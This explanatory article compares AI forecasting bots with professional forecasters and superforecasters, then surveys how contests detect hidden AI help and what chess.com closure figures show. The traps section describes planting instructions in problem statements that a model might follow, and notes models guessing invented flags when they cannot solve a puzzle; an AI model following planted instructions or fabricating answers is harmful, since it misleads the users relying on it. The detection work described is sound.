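Testing on future events matters because a model asked to "forecast" past events can find the outcomes through web searches. Many claims that AI forecasts as well as experts rest on such tests, called backtests. Metaculus (2026) reviewed one system that beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better, and someone who always answers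 50% scores 0.25. The system beat the crowd only after its developers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's, and another researcher could not reproduce the result on different questions.

In the spring 2026 tournament, a new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. The professionals had three days to answer each of their questions, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, so neither side had much fresher news than the other. Of the 99 questions that both sides answered, 63 were yes/no, 27 were numeric and 9 were multiple choice.

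The main comparison is between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots. Metaculus picks professionals who have excellent records on the site and explain their reasoning clearly. It picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, because using the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky on them and make the team look better than it was. A team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts. For numerical questions, Metaculus averages the members' probability distributions.

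The head-to-head score for one question is

100 × (ln p_A − ln p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that sides A and B gave to what actually happened. Suppose the bots say 0.7, the professionals say 0.8, and the event happens. The bots score 100 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.8), or about −13.4. If the event does not happen, the bots gave 0.3 to the true outcome and the professionals gave 0.2, so the bots score about +40.5. If 0.8 was the right probability, the bots lose an average of 2.6 points on such questions.

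A score of zero means the two sides were equally accurate. A team would average about −20 if it answered 50% whenever the professionals rightly said 80%, and about −1.25 if it answered 73%.

### Six seasons of results

| Season | Question types | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Professionals who beat every single bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | Yes/no | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | – |
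| Q4 2024 | Yes/no | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | – |
| Q1 2025 | All three | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Q2 2025 | All three | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 10 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | All three | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 9 of 10 |
| Summer 2026 | – | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 4 of 10 |

The summer scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The summer interval is an estimate based on his p-value of 0.935.

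The gap shows no steady trend over the first four seasons. The intervals overlap so much that, as Metaculus pointed out, the true gap could have been about −15 throughout. But the bots were probably improving. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run different models with the same simple instructions, and its GPT-4o bot fell from 4th of 55 bots in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth. This is a rough measure of the other bots' improvement, because the GPT-4o bot's knowledge was getting out of date and Metaculus made small changes to the bot.

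If the bots were improving, something else must have kept the gap open. One possible cause is the numeric and multiple-choice questions that Metaculus added in Q1 2025. Wilson and Bash found that the bot team scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions that season and −9.8 on yes/no questions. The professionals may also have improved, since they had practised as a team and had better AI research tools. Those whom Metaculus asked said that learning to work together had helped more than the tools.

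The change in spring 2026 was too large to be due to chance. The bottom of that season's interval, −4.87, is above the top of the interval for Q2 2025, −11.41. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes/no questions and −5.02 on multiple choice, and it beat the professionals on numeric questions with +3.47, although these subsets are small. The interval was also less than half as wide as in Q2 2025, with about the same number of questions, which means the two teams' scores on individual questions seldom differed by as much as before.

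Metaculus's series has no match against professionals for autumn 2025, so the gap could have closed at any time between the middle of 2025 and early 2026. Student hacking contest results changed in roughly the same period.

### What "not statistically distinguishable" means

In spring 2026 the professionals were ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin. The p-value was 0.247, so if the two teams were equally good, the professionals would finish at least that far ahead in about a quarter of such tournaments.

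The interval fits anything from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so this does not show that the teams were equal. If the professionals led by 4.87 points, the bots would be answering about 66% when the right answer was 80%, which would matter to anyone relying on them. With scores as spread out as they were that spring, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions, eight times as many, to clearly distinguish a lead of 1.25 points from luck.

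The summer result is closer to zero, but its wider interval makes it weaker evidence that the teams were close. An average of the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, puts the professionals about one point ahead, with an interval from roughly four points ahead to two points behind.

The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin toss. But a team can win most of the questions without being more accurate overall. If the professionals give an event a 95% chance and the bots give it 90%, the bots lose 5.4 points when the event happens and gain 69.3 when it doesn't. The two sides would break even if such events happened about 93% of the time. Metaculus reports that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the professionals' wins.

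The individual ranking favours the professionals more than the team comparison does, for two reasons. Each professional had the help of nine colleagues, because they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus also ranks individuals by total score, which penalises bots that miss questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions in spring. Ranked by average score, it would have come fifth, behind four professionals, though that average is very uncertain because it covers fewer questions.

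Combining bots also improves their forecasts, up to a point. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots made the forecasts worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal public tournament with about fifty questions. Metaculus entered its own simple bot in three of the cups below, and start-ups and hobbyists entered more complex bots.

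| Cup | Best-placed bot | Metaculus's own bot, among all entrants | Among entrants who answered over 75% of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 8th (Mantic) | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 4th (Mantic) | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 3rd (Preseen) | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |
| Summer 2026, on 20 August | 1st (laertes) | – | – |

The last two columns, from Metaculus, show why a rank in a public tournament can mislead. Finishing 33rd of 1,130 puts a bot in the top 3%, but most entrants answer only some of the questions, so they have little chance of a high total. Compared with people who answered most of the questions, Metaculus's simple bot ranked in the bottom half.

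The best bots were much stronger. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while the cup was still under way, reported that by 20 August a bot called laertes was first with 660.6 points, ahead of a human, benshindel, with 620.6, and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the start-ups that enter bots, but describes such results as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

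With fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Of the ten best humans in the spring cup, only two were in the top ten when Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings. Two of the spring's leading bots were also in the top ten, but Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. When many bots compete, one may finish near the top by chance even if none is better than the best people. The best rank achieved by any bot improved steadily over four cups. This trend is more informative than any one rank, but part of it may come from the growing number of bots.

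Preseen's bot also beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest with only financial questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, bots may be very slightly better than the best humans in finance and very slightly worse in everything else. This split is plausible because finance has plenty of data, which a bot can search far faster than a person, but one contest can't establish it.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

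ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

Superforecasters were still ahead of the best model in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had dropped from second to 22nd on the leaderboard in a year. The superforecasters' lead had shrunk to 0.017 by the time the institute published *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

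In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

The human forecasts are the weak point of the comparison. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, using none of the questions that the latest models answered. It therefore adjusts every score for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is racing against people who "left the track two years ago". The company has a commercial interest in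 the answer, but its objection is sound because people forecasting today could use AI tools that did not exist in 2024. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Early rankings can also change quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after the outcomes of more questions were known. That leaderboard uses only data questions, which suit models that can look up a lot of historical data. By July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters there.

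The market questions have a different problem, because ForecastBench gives entrants the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters' scores with the scores they would have got by copying that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. Copying the price would have done about as well as either, so their near-equal scores on these questions are weak evidence about which is better at working out a probability from scratch.

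All three comparisons, despite their different weaknesses, now put the best systems close to the best people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (November 2026) went a little further, writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans. "Equal" fits the evidence better than "beat", because the professionals still had a tiny lead in the one comparison where both sides answered the same new questions under controlled conditions.

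### What the comparisons leave out

Metaculus knows which entrants are bots, but it doesn't record how much its human entrants use AI. De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. The effect on accuracy could be large. In a study of 991 people that Metaculus cites, forecasters with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, were 24–28% more accurate.

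So the tournaments compare AI working alone with skilled people who have an unknown amount of AI help, which makes the bots' draw more impressive. If professionals who use AI do no better than bots, their own judgement may be adding little. The tournaments can't settle this, because Metaculus has no team of professionals who see the bots' forecasts. If such a team beat both the bots and the professionals who don't see those forecasts, people would still be adding something.

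The bots' accuracy may partly come from human forecasters, because a bot can look up what crowds on other sites predict for similar questions. After the Q2 2025 tournament, 7 of the 19 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey said their bots did this. In spring 2026, bots that checked similar questions or markets tended to score higher, though the link could be chance. Professionals can look at the same markets, so this does not make the match unfair. However, bots might do worse on questions no crowd has considered.

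Bots also had an advantage on some numeric questions because of how forecasts were entered. On a question about how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, a program can put all its probability on whole numbers, while a person drawing a curve on the website wastes some of it on the fractions in between. Metaculus converted such questions to a fairer format when it found them. Its software also helped some bots by rejecting numeric forecasts that placed almost no probability within the allowed range, which spared them their worst scores.

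The questions in the spring 2026 tournament were all about events between January and May, and two-thirds of the yes/no questions had the answer "no". A bot that reads the news quickly and expects little to change has an advantage on questions like these. The results are much weaker evidence of how well bots forecast events decades away or without precedent, where a forecaster has few similar cases to learn from. Alexander notes that forecasters also need to answer conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, and that researchers don't yet know how well AI handles them.

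A tie might also reflect the limits of prediction. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable and people are already near the limit. Two seasons near zero are consistent with this, but equally consistent with bots that are on their way to passing the professionals. Only further seasons can distinguish the two explanations.

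### What did the winning bots do differently?

At first, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus's simple bots search for news once, ask a model for five forecasts and combine them. One running on OpenAI's o1 won the Q1 2025 tournament, and another running on o3 came second in the next. The winner, built by a hobbyist called Panshul42, wrote separate reports on how often similar events had happened and on the particular case. It searched in six or seven steps and combined five forecasts from three models. Its lead over Metaculus's bot was within the margin of error.

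There was already an exception in Q1 2025, when a bot called twsummerbot came 8th using GPT-4o, by then an old model, while Metaculus's simple GPT-4o bot came 44th of 45. The maker of twsummerbot had given the model tools to search and work in several steps.

By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey used a leading model, and differences in the software around the model began to show in the bots' results. The top five bots beat a simple Metaculus bot running a comparable model by 5 to 11 points per question, a gap Metaculus equates with about nine months of progress in the models. In spring 2026, Metaculus's best simple bot came only 18th of 173. Metaculus also ran eight models that spring at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher setting.

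The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research in parallel. It took screenshots of the web pages that would decide a question and had a model read them, then combined the forecasts from several runs. Metaculus attributes this description to the bot's maker and doesn't claim that these methods explain the win.

Surveys add little, because their findings rarely repeat from one season to the next. Among the prize winners of autumn 2025, bots did better if they capped their forecasts to avoid extreme probabilities (a correlation of 0.48) or calculated how often similar events happen (0.38). In spring 2026, both correlations were close to zero. Metaculus tested 33 features that season, and using GPT-5.4 correlated most strongly with a bot's score, at 0.42. Four features passed the usual test of significance, but one or two would be expected to by chance, and none passed after Metaculus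 corrected for the number of tests.

The effect of reliability is easier to measure. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring, reported that the bot had lost 80 points on one earlier question because of a units error, and about 150 points by missing ten questions.

As soon as bots drew level with professional forecasters, ordinary entrants could build them without a laboratory's private model or a large budget. Seven of the ten best bot makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists, and nine of the ten highest-placed survey respondents used GPT-5.4, which anyone could pay to use. In autumn 2025, the top 15 prize winners spent about $1.40 per question. By contrast, OpenAI's winning entries at AtCoder ran on models it had not yet released.

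## How is hidden AI help detected?

Entrants in Metaculus's tournaments declare their bots, but in online chess, and in programming and hacking contests that ban AI, people who use it try to hide it. Chess has the most developed detection methods. Organisers can identify someone who follows an engine for much of a game, but they usually miss someone who consults it once or twice. When they screen many thousands of players, even a very accurate test flags some honest ones. Programming and hacking contests have less to measure, so their organisers rely more on traps, interviews and supervision.

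### Comparing a player's moves with an engine's

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known method. It compares how often a player chose the engine's preferred move with how often an honest player of the same rating would probably choose it.

An engine first gives every legal move in a position a value, measured in pawns. Regan's model turns these values into the probabilities that a person would choose each move. In the version he published with Guy Haworth in 2011, the formula is

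p_i = p_0^a, where a = exp((d_i / s)^c)

Here p_0 is the probability of the best move, p_i is the probability of another move, and d_i is how many pawns worse that other move is. A player with a low s notices small differences between moves, and a player with a high c rarely makes large mistakes. Regan estimates s and c from games by players at each rating. The probabilities in any position must add up to 1.

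Suppose a player can choose between the best move, one a tenth of a pawn worse and one a full pawn worse. If s is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the player will choose the best move about 67% of the time, the second about 33% and the third almost never. A weaker player with an s of 0.2 will choose the best move about 62% of the time and the worst about 1%.

Suppose a player faces 200 positions over eight games, not counting opening moves, which players often know by heart. If the model gives the engine's first choice a probability of 0.5 in every position, an honest player should match the engine about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. A player who matches it 128 times has 28 more matches than expected, which gives a z-score of 28 / 7.07, or about 4. Honest players reach a z-score of 4 in roughly one performance in 30,000.

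That figure depends on the player's rating being accurate. A teenager who is improving quickly may be better than their rating shows. If the true probability is 0.54 per position, the expected number of matches is 108 and the z-score falls to 2.8. About one honest performance in 440 would score at least that high.

The calculation also treats the positions as independent, like coin tosses. But one plan can determine several moves in a row, so the number of matches may vary more than the formula implies. If the standard deviation were 15% larger, the z-score would be 3.4, and honest players would reach it about once in 3,500 performances.

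### Screening many players

Even a correct z-score of 4 is weaker evidence when it comes from a large search. Among 100,000 honest performances, about three will score 4 or more by luck. According to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the site analyses about 20 million games a day, or 40 million individual performances. If it closed an account whenever a performance scored 4 or more, it would punish nearly 1,300 honest players a day.

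A higher cut-off reduces these errors. At a z-score of 5, an organiser would expect about one false alarm in every 3.5 million honest performances. But the player in the example would need 136 matches to reach that level, so 128 would no longer be enough.

A disciplinary body can also look for other evidence. FIDE's ethics chamber applied the "comfortable satisfaction" standard in *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* (2026), a ruling on public accusations of cheating. In sports law, this standard lies between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A z-score of 4 comes much closer to meeting it if an arbiter has also found a phone in the player's pocket, because very few honest players will have both. The score also counts for more if the arbiter suspected the player before running the test, because the player was then not singled out for having the most extreme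 score among 100,000 players.

### Why occasional help is hard to catch

Suppose the same player takes two moves per game from an engine, or 16 moves over the eight games. The player would have found about half of those moves anyway, so the help adds only about eight matches with the engine's choices. The z-score is then about 1.1, and one honest player in eight scores at least that high. On average, the z-score would reach 4 only after about 100 games.

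Help with just two moves can decide a game if it comes at critical moments, especially between strong players who make few mistakes. A normal z-score therefore shows only that a player did not have much help.

Chess sites try to fill this gap with more data. Chess.com's system uses more than 100 gameplay factors and closes an account when their combination is extremely improbable. About 85% of its closures happen without human review, but a panel of titled players and analysts decides titled players' cases. The company does not publish its factors because cheaters could use them to avoid detection. It warns that the "accuracy" score it shows players after a game is not a test for cheating, because an honest player can score highly for many reasons.

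### Why accurate tests accuse innocent people

How far an organiser can trust a test depends on how common cheating is. Let b be the share of entrants who cheat, t the share of cheats whom the test catches, and f the share of honest entrants whom it wrongly flags. Then

share of flagged entrants who cheated = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The table shows what happens with 10,000 entrants and a test that catches 80% of cheats.

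| Share who cheat | False-alarm rate | Cheats flagged | Honest entrants flagged | Share of flagged entrants who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 1% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

If one entrant in a hundred cheats, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag more innocent people than cheaters. If one in ten cheats, nine out of ten people flagged by the same test will be cheaters. Organisers do not know which case applies, because the share who cheat is what they are trying to find out.

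A second test can clear most of the honest entrants flagged by the first. If organisers apply another test with the same 80% and 1% rates to the 179 people flagged in the table's second row, it will flag 64 of the cheats and about one honest entrant. But this works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A talented newcomer may solve problems both unusually fast and well, and so fail two tests for the same innocent reason.

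### Copied code and code written by AI

Programming sites have long checked for people who copy from each other. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) draws on seven semesters of teaching the subject at Purdue University to explain why these checks often fail. The standard tool is Moss, which Alex Aiken developed in 1994. A class of 100 students has 4,950 pairs of programs, too many to compare by hand. Moss takes short sequences from each program as fingerprints, compares every pair and lists the pairs that share the most. It can find matches even if someone has renamed the variables.

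Moss works poorly on short problems because there are few sensible ways to solve them, so honest programs look alike. Dickey cites an analysis of exercises with solutions of about ten lines, in which Moss flagged 93% of submissions as similar although nothing suggested cheating. Moss's creators warn that it does not show why two programs are similar, so a person has to decide.

A contestant who gets a new program from an AI model has not copied another entrant, so a similarity checker has nothing to match it with. In experiments that Dickey cites, ChatGPT's programs often resembled students' programs less than the students' programs resembled one another. Models can also write the same solution in many ways, so when someone sells a solution to hundreds of contestants, their submissions may no longer look alike. The contestants and officials whom Pan and colleagues interviewed saw this as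 a worse form of an old kind of cheating.

Reviewers can look for signs that a model wrote the code, such as an elaborate solution to an easy problem. But honest people can write that way too. The volunteers behind one database of suspected cheats cut automation to a minimum after their early detectors produced too many false accusations. "You can't have a tool that outs people and still be wrong," one of them told Pan and colleagues. The volunteers later had to remove a group of labels based on a coding idiom common in AI-written programs. A second reviewer now confirms each case.

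Another volunteer suggested that sites learn each contestant's style and look for sudden changes, but warned that a change could also come from switching programming language, editor or template.

### Setting traps

Some platforms bait their problem statements with an instruction that a model might follow but a person would not. If a contestant gives the statement to a chatbot and submits the answer unread, traces of the bait may show up in the program.

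Bait is becoming less useful as models get better at ignoring planted instructions. An organiser of the 2026 RITSEC hacking contest wrote on sylvie.fyi that they had considered using it but decided it wouldn't affect any competent agent. Someone who takes the bait has probably used AI, but avoiding it doesn't rule out AI use, since the contestant may have used a better model. Contestants who take it should still have a chance to explain, because many platforms tolerate machine translation of problem statements, and a person reading a translation might follow a strange instruction in good faith.

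Volunteers have had more success by planting faulty solutions. Pan and colleagues describe an operation in which volunteers leaked programs to Telegram groups where contestants trade answers. The programs worked on ordinary inputs but failed on an obscure case. When the judge tested that case, hundreds of submissions failed. AI had rewritten the submissions, so they no longer looked alike, but they still had the same mistake.

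This trap catches what Moss misses because it depends on a program's logic, which usually survives rewriting. An honest contestant might make the same mistake, so the planted fault has to be one that people rarely make. The trap also can't detect contestants who work with a model directly and never join such a group.

The order in which someone solves problems can also raise suspicion. Pan and colleagues interviewed a coordinator of beginner contests who generates sample AI solutions to help spot suspicious patterns on the scoreboard, such as accounts that solve the hardest problem but skip easier ones. But honest contestants sometimes skip easier problems too, as some did in Codeforces Global Round 29 because of a misleading scoreboard.

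RITSEC's organisers instead looked at how quickly teams solved puzzles. They banned contestants from using AI to solve them, and wrote several that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a model almost no time. In one, a program was hidden in the code that sets a web page's appearance, which had been written to imitate a computer processor. Players had to notice this, recognise the processor, extract its program and work out what it did. None of the steps was very hard, but many teams finished all of them within ten minutes.

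The organisers used speed to choose which teams to examine more closely, but disqualified nobody for speed alone. A separate rule against holding back flags stopped teams from claiming they had solved a puzzle earlier and submitted it later.

Most of the disqualifications came from invented flags. When a model can't solve a puzzle, it may guess a flag that fits the puzzle's theme and the required format. A contestant who copies the model's output without reading it will submit the guess. RITSEC's organisers considered this such clear evidence that they disqualified teams immediately and dealt with objections afterwards.

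The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, or about 13%. That understates how many teams used AI, because they mainly examined teams near the top of the ranking. Of the top 50 teams on CTFtime, 36 entered, and the organisers disqualified 28 of those 36.

### Asking for an explanation

RITSEC's organisers also asked suspicious teams to explain how they had solved a puzzle. Teams that had done the work answered eagerly and often gave their opinions of the puzzle. But most of the teams asked sent immaculately formatted documents that read as if AI had written them, and in blatant cases this was enough to disqualify them.

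The model that solved a puzzle can easily write an explanation of the solution too, so a conversation is a better test. In Dickey's courses, teachers hold short individual interviews after students submit their programs. Students who can't explain their program, describe where they got stuck, or rewrite an important part of it probably did not write it. An interview only tests understanding, though, so a strong contestant who has studied a model's answer could pass.

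Interviews also take time, which matters more in an open contest than in a class of 100. One contestant suggested to Pan and colleagues an "audit lottery", in which organisers would pick accepted solutions at random after each round and question the people who submitted them. The rated Codeforces rounds of 2022 to 2025 averaged about 14,400 entrants, so interviewing one in a hundred for ten minutes each would take 24 hours of staff time per round. A cheat who entered 50 rounds would have about a 40% chance of being interviewed at least once, so the lottery might deter people even if it caught few in any one round.

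### Comparing online and on-site results

Pan and colleagues also propose comparing online ratings with results from proctored contests. Organisers might review anyone whose online rating jumps by 500 points or more while their on-site results stay poor. Under Elo, a player who improves by 500 points has an expected score of 0.95 against their former self, so a real gain of that size should be visible on site. The ICPC and IOI already ask finalists to declare their online ratings.

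Like Regan's approach, this method compares a performance with an independent record of the person's ability. But it only works for people who compete in both settings, and many online entrants never attend a proctored contest. ICPC results belong to a team of three, so they are weak evidence of one member's ability. People may also do worse on site because they are nervous, or better online because they have improved since their last on-site contest. A gap is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

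### Supervision

Organisers who watch the contestants need to infer much less. At major on-site programming contests, staff even search contestants on the way in.

Chess.com tries to do something similar in people's homes. Its Proctor software requires most players to use two cameras, usually those of a computer and a phone. Proctor records sound and video. Staff may ask a player to show the room or the computer's display settings, which would reveal a second monitor. Other people may be in the room as long as they do not discuss the games. Chess.com announced that Proctor would be compulsory in all prize events from September 2025, although it still lists some, such as the Speed Chess Championship, as not requiring it.

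Cameras are most useful for catching the occasional help that a z-score misses, because a glance at another screen may be visible even if it affects only one move. They are much harder to use in programming contests with thousands of entrants. One problem setter suggested to Pan and colleagues that every contestant work in a locked browser supplied by the platform. A platform official replied that this would be expensive, would break on some computers and would start an endless contest between cheaters and detectors. Both worried about contestants with slow machines or poor connections.

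### The cost of getting it wrong

Suspicion can do harm even when no official test supports it. Starting in 2023, former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik posted statistics on social media about players whose results he considered anomalous, many of them in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly prize event. On 3 July 2026, a three-member chamber of FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission unanimously found him guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. A majority found him guilty on six other charges, including making reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating, and not guilty on three.

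Kramnik argued that he had accused no one. He said that he had published accurate data and asked for investigations, that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his requests, and that other players had insulted him. The majority of the chamber held that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results amounted to accusing them, and that he should have used FIDE's confidential procedure. The chamber's chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on five of the charges. He argued that publishing statistics was not an accusation and that other leading players had voiced similar concerns about the event.

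Part of the dispute was about winning streaks. FIDE's Fair Play Commission consulted Regan and other experts, who found that the streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the players Kramnik had questioned, were consistent with normal play. Long streaks become more likely as someone plays more games. A player who wins 90% of games has less than a 1% chance of winning the next 45, but over 10,000 games should have about nine separate streaks of at least 45 wins.

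Kramnik replied that he had studied "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks, and that the experts had misrepresented his method. The chamber accepted that their report could not definitively prove his system unreliable, because he had not fully disclosed it. But it considered the quality of his statistics separately from how he published them. The majority decided that a method without scientific validation did not justify public allegations. The chamber also noted that nobody responsible for the established detection systems, including Regan's, uses them to publish data on named individuals.

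According to the ruling, David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, told FIDE that the accusations had caused him panic attacks and severe distress, though Kramnik denies ever accusing him. The Fair Play Commission said that Kramnik's posts had also significantly affected Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster who died in October 2025. It mentioned his death as context without suggesting that Kramnik had caused it, and Kramnik denies any connection.

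The chamber banned Kramnik from FIDE competitions and from official roles in chess for two years. It suspended the second year, provided he commits no further breach during a three-year probation, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. The sanction could still change on appeal. The Court of Arbitration for Sport set the hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

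Organisers who run their own detection systems report few mistakes. An official of a programming site other than Codeforces gave Pan and colleagues records of ten recent contests, which showed only a handful of reversals among thousands of sanctions. Chess.com granted 0.2% of about 28,000 appeals in the first quarter of 2025, or roughly 56. RITSEC overturned one of about 20 decisions.

The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because the organisation that imposed the penalty usually decides the appeal, and a player can hardly rebut a test whose details are secret. Chess.com says it accepts a small number of false positives because a threshold high enough to avoid almost all of them would let tens of thousands of cheats continue. A Harvard statistician reviewed its algorithms in 2016 and the US Chess Federation endorsed its system in 2020, but both reviews are several years old.

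Some people labeled as cheats do not appeal. One contestant who denounced AI cheating to Pan and colleagues later appeared in a volunteer-run database of cheats. The contestant called the label "unlucky but reasonable" and opened a new account.

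## What do chess cheating figures show?

Chess.com, the largest chess site, closed roughly 130,000 to 160,000 accounts a month in the first half of 2026 for breaking its fair-play rules, or about one active player in 200. A year earlier the figure was about 105,000 a month. New users and faster detection can explain most of the rise, so the rise is weak evidence that cheating has become more common. The figures begin long after computers became better than people at chess, so they cannot show how engine use first spread.

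### Chess since Deep Blue

In 1997, IBM's purpose-built chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By 2006, the engine Deep Fritz could beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on an ordinary computer. Today a free phone app is stronger than any human player. In 2022, Magnus Carlsen, a five-time world champion, called cheating "an existential threat to the game" (Schu and Haller, *Cheating and Doping in Chess*).

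People still play and watch chess. In early December 2026 the world champion, Gukesh D, was two points behind his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, in their title match. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) describes a game in which both players ran very short of time and Gukesh was close to losing but drew after Sindarov blundered on move 32. Anyone following with an engine could see the mistake at once.

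### Chess.com's monthly totals

Chess.com publishes its account closures in monthly notes. The highest total in the table comes from *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, the latest from *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026), and the oldest from *Chess.com Month in Review* (2020). Titled players hold a rank such as grandmaster or master.

| Month | Accounts closed | Titled players among them | Share of active players |
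|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 14,216 | 24 | – |
| June 2025 | 118,996 | 25 | – |
| September 2025 | about 125,000 | 24 | – |
| October 2025 | about 105,000 | 18 | – |
| November 2025 | 126,000 | 16 | – |
| December 2025 | 136,000 | 11 | 0.48% |
| January 2026 | 152,000 | 11 | 0.52% |
| February 2026 | 130,000 | 11 | – |
| March 2026 | 130,217 | 18 | – |
| May 2026 | 163,856 | 20 | – |
| June 2026 | 148,623 | 18 | – |

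*100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, by TarjeiJS, reports that Chess.com was closing more than 100,000 accounts a month in mid-2025, which the company put at 0.3% of monthly active users. *Fair Play Update* (2026) gives 0.52% for January, which looks like a steep rise in half a year.

The two shares probably have different denominators. January's numbers imply about 29 million active players (152,000 / 0.0052), while 100,000 closures at 0.3% imply about 33 million. The number of monthly players is unlikely to have shrunk, because the number of daily players grew by 17.7% in the year to early 2026. If both grew at the same rate, Chess.com had about 25 million monthly players in early 2025, and its 105,000 closures a month were about 0.42% of them. The average for the first quarter of 2026 was about 0.47%, so the share rose only slightly on this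 estimate.

Other published shares are harder to use. GamesBeat's *Chess.com closes 100k accounts monthly for fair play violations* describes the 0.3% as a share of all accounts, which can't be right, because 0.3% of the site's 250 million registered accounts would be 750,000, not 100,000. Chess.com's assessment in 2022 was that "fewer than 0.14% of players cheat", according to chess24. Its help page now puts the share at fewer than one percent. Neither figure comes with a time period, and the share of players who cheat in a month can be very different from the share who have ever cheated.

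The figures for Lichess, the donation-funded rival, are about growth. Lichess's *100,000,000 games played* reported 260,000 completed games a day, twice as many as a year before. The evidence on enforcement therefore comes from one company, whose business depends on players trusting that its games are fair.

### Why closures can double while cheating stays level

The number of accounts a site closes is the product of three things:

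closures = players × share who cheat × share of cheats caught

Suppose a chess site has 20 million players in one month, 0.5% of them cheat, and the site catches half of the cheaters, closing 50,000 accounts. A year later it has 25 million players, 0.5% still cheat, and it catches 80% of the cheaters, closing 100,000 accounts. Dividing closures by the number of players corrects for the growth in players but not for the better detection, so the share of accounts closed still rises from 0.25% to 0.4%.

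Chess.com's reports show that the share of cheaters it catches changes over time. *September-October 2017 Anti-Abuse Report* (2017) predicted "a spike of daily closures" because the site was about to analyse every correspondence player who had ever been rated above 2000. The August *Fair Play Update* (2025) attributes a small increase in closures to better detection of people who cheat soon after opening an account.

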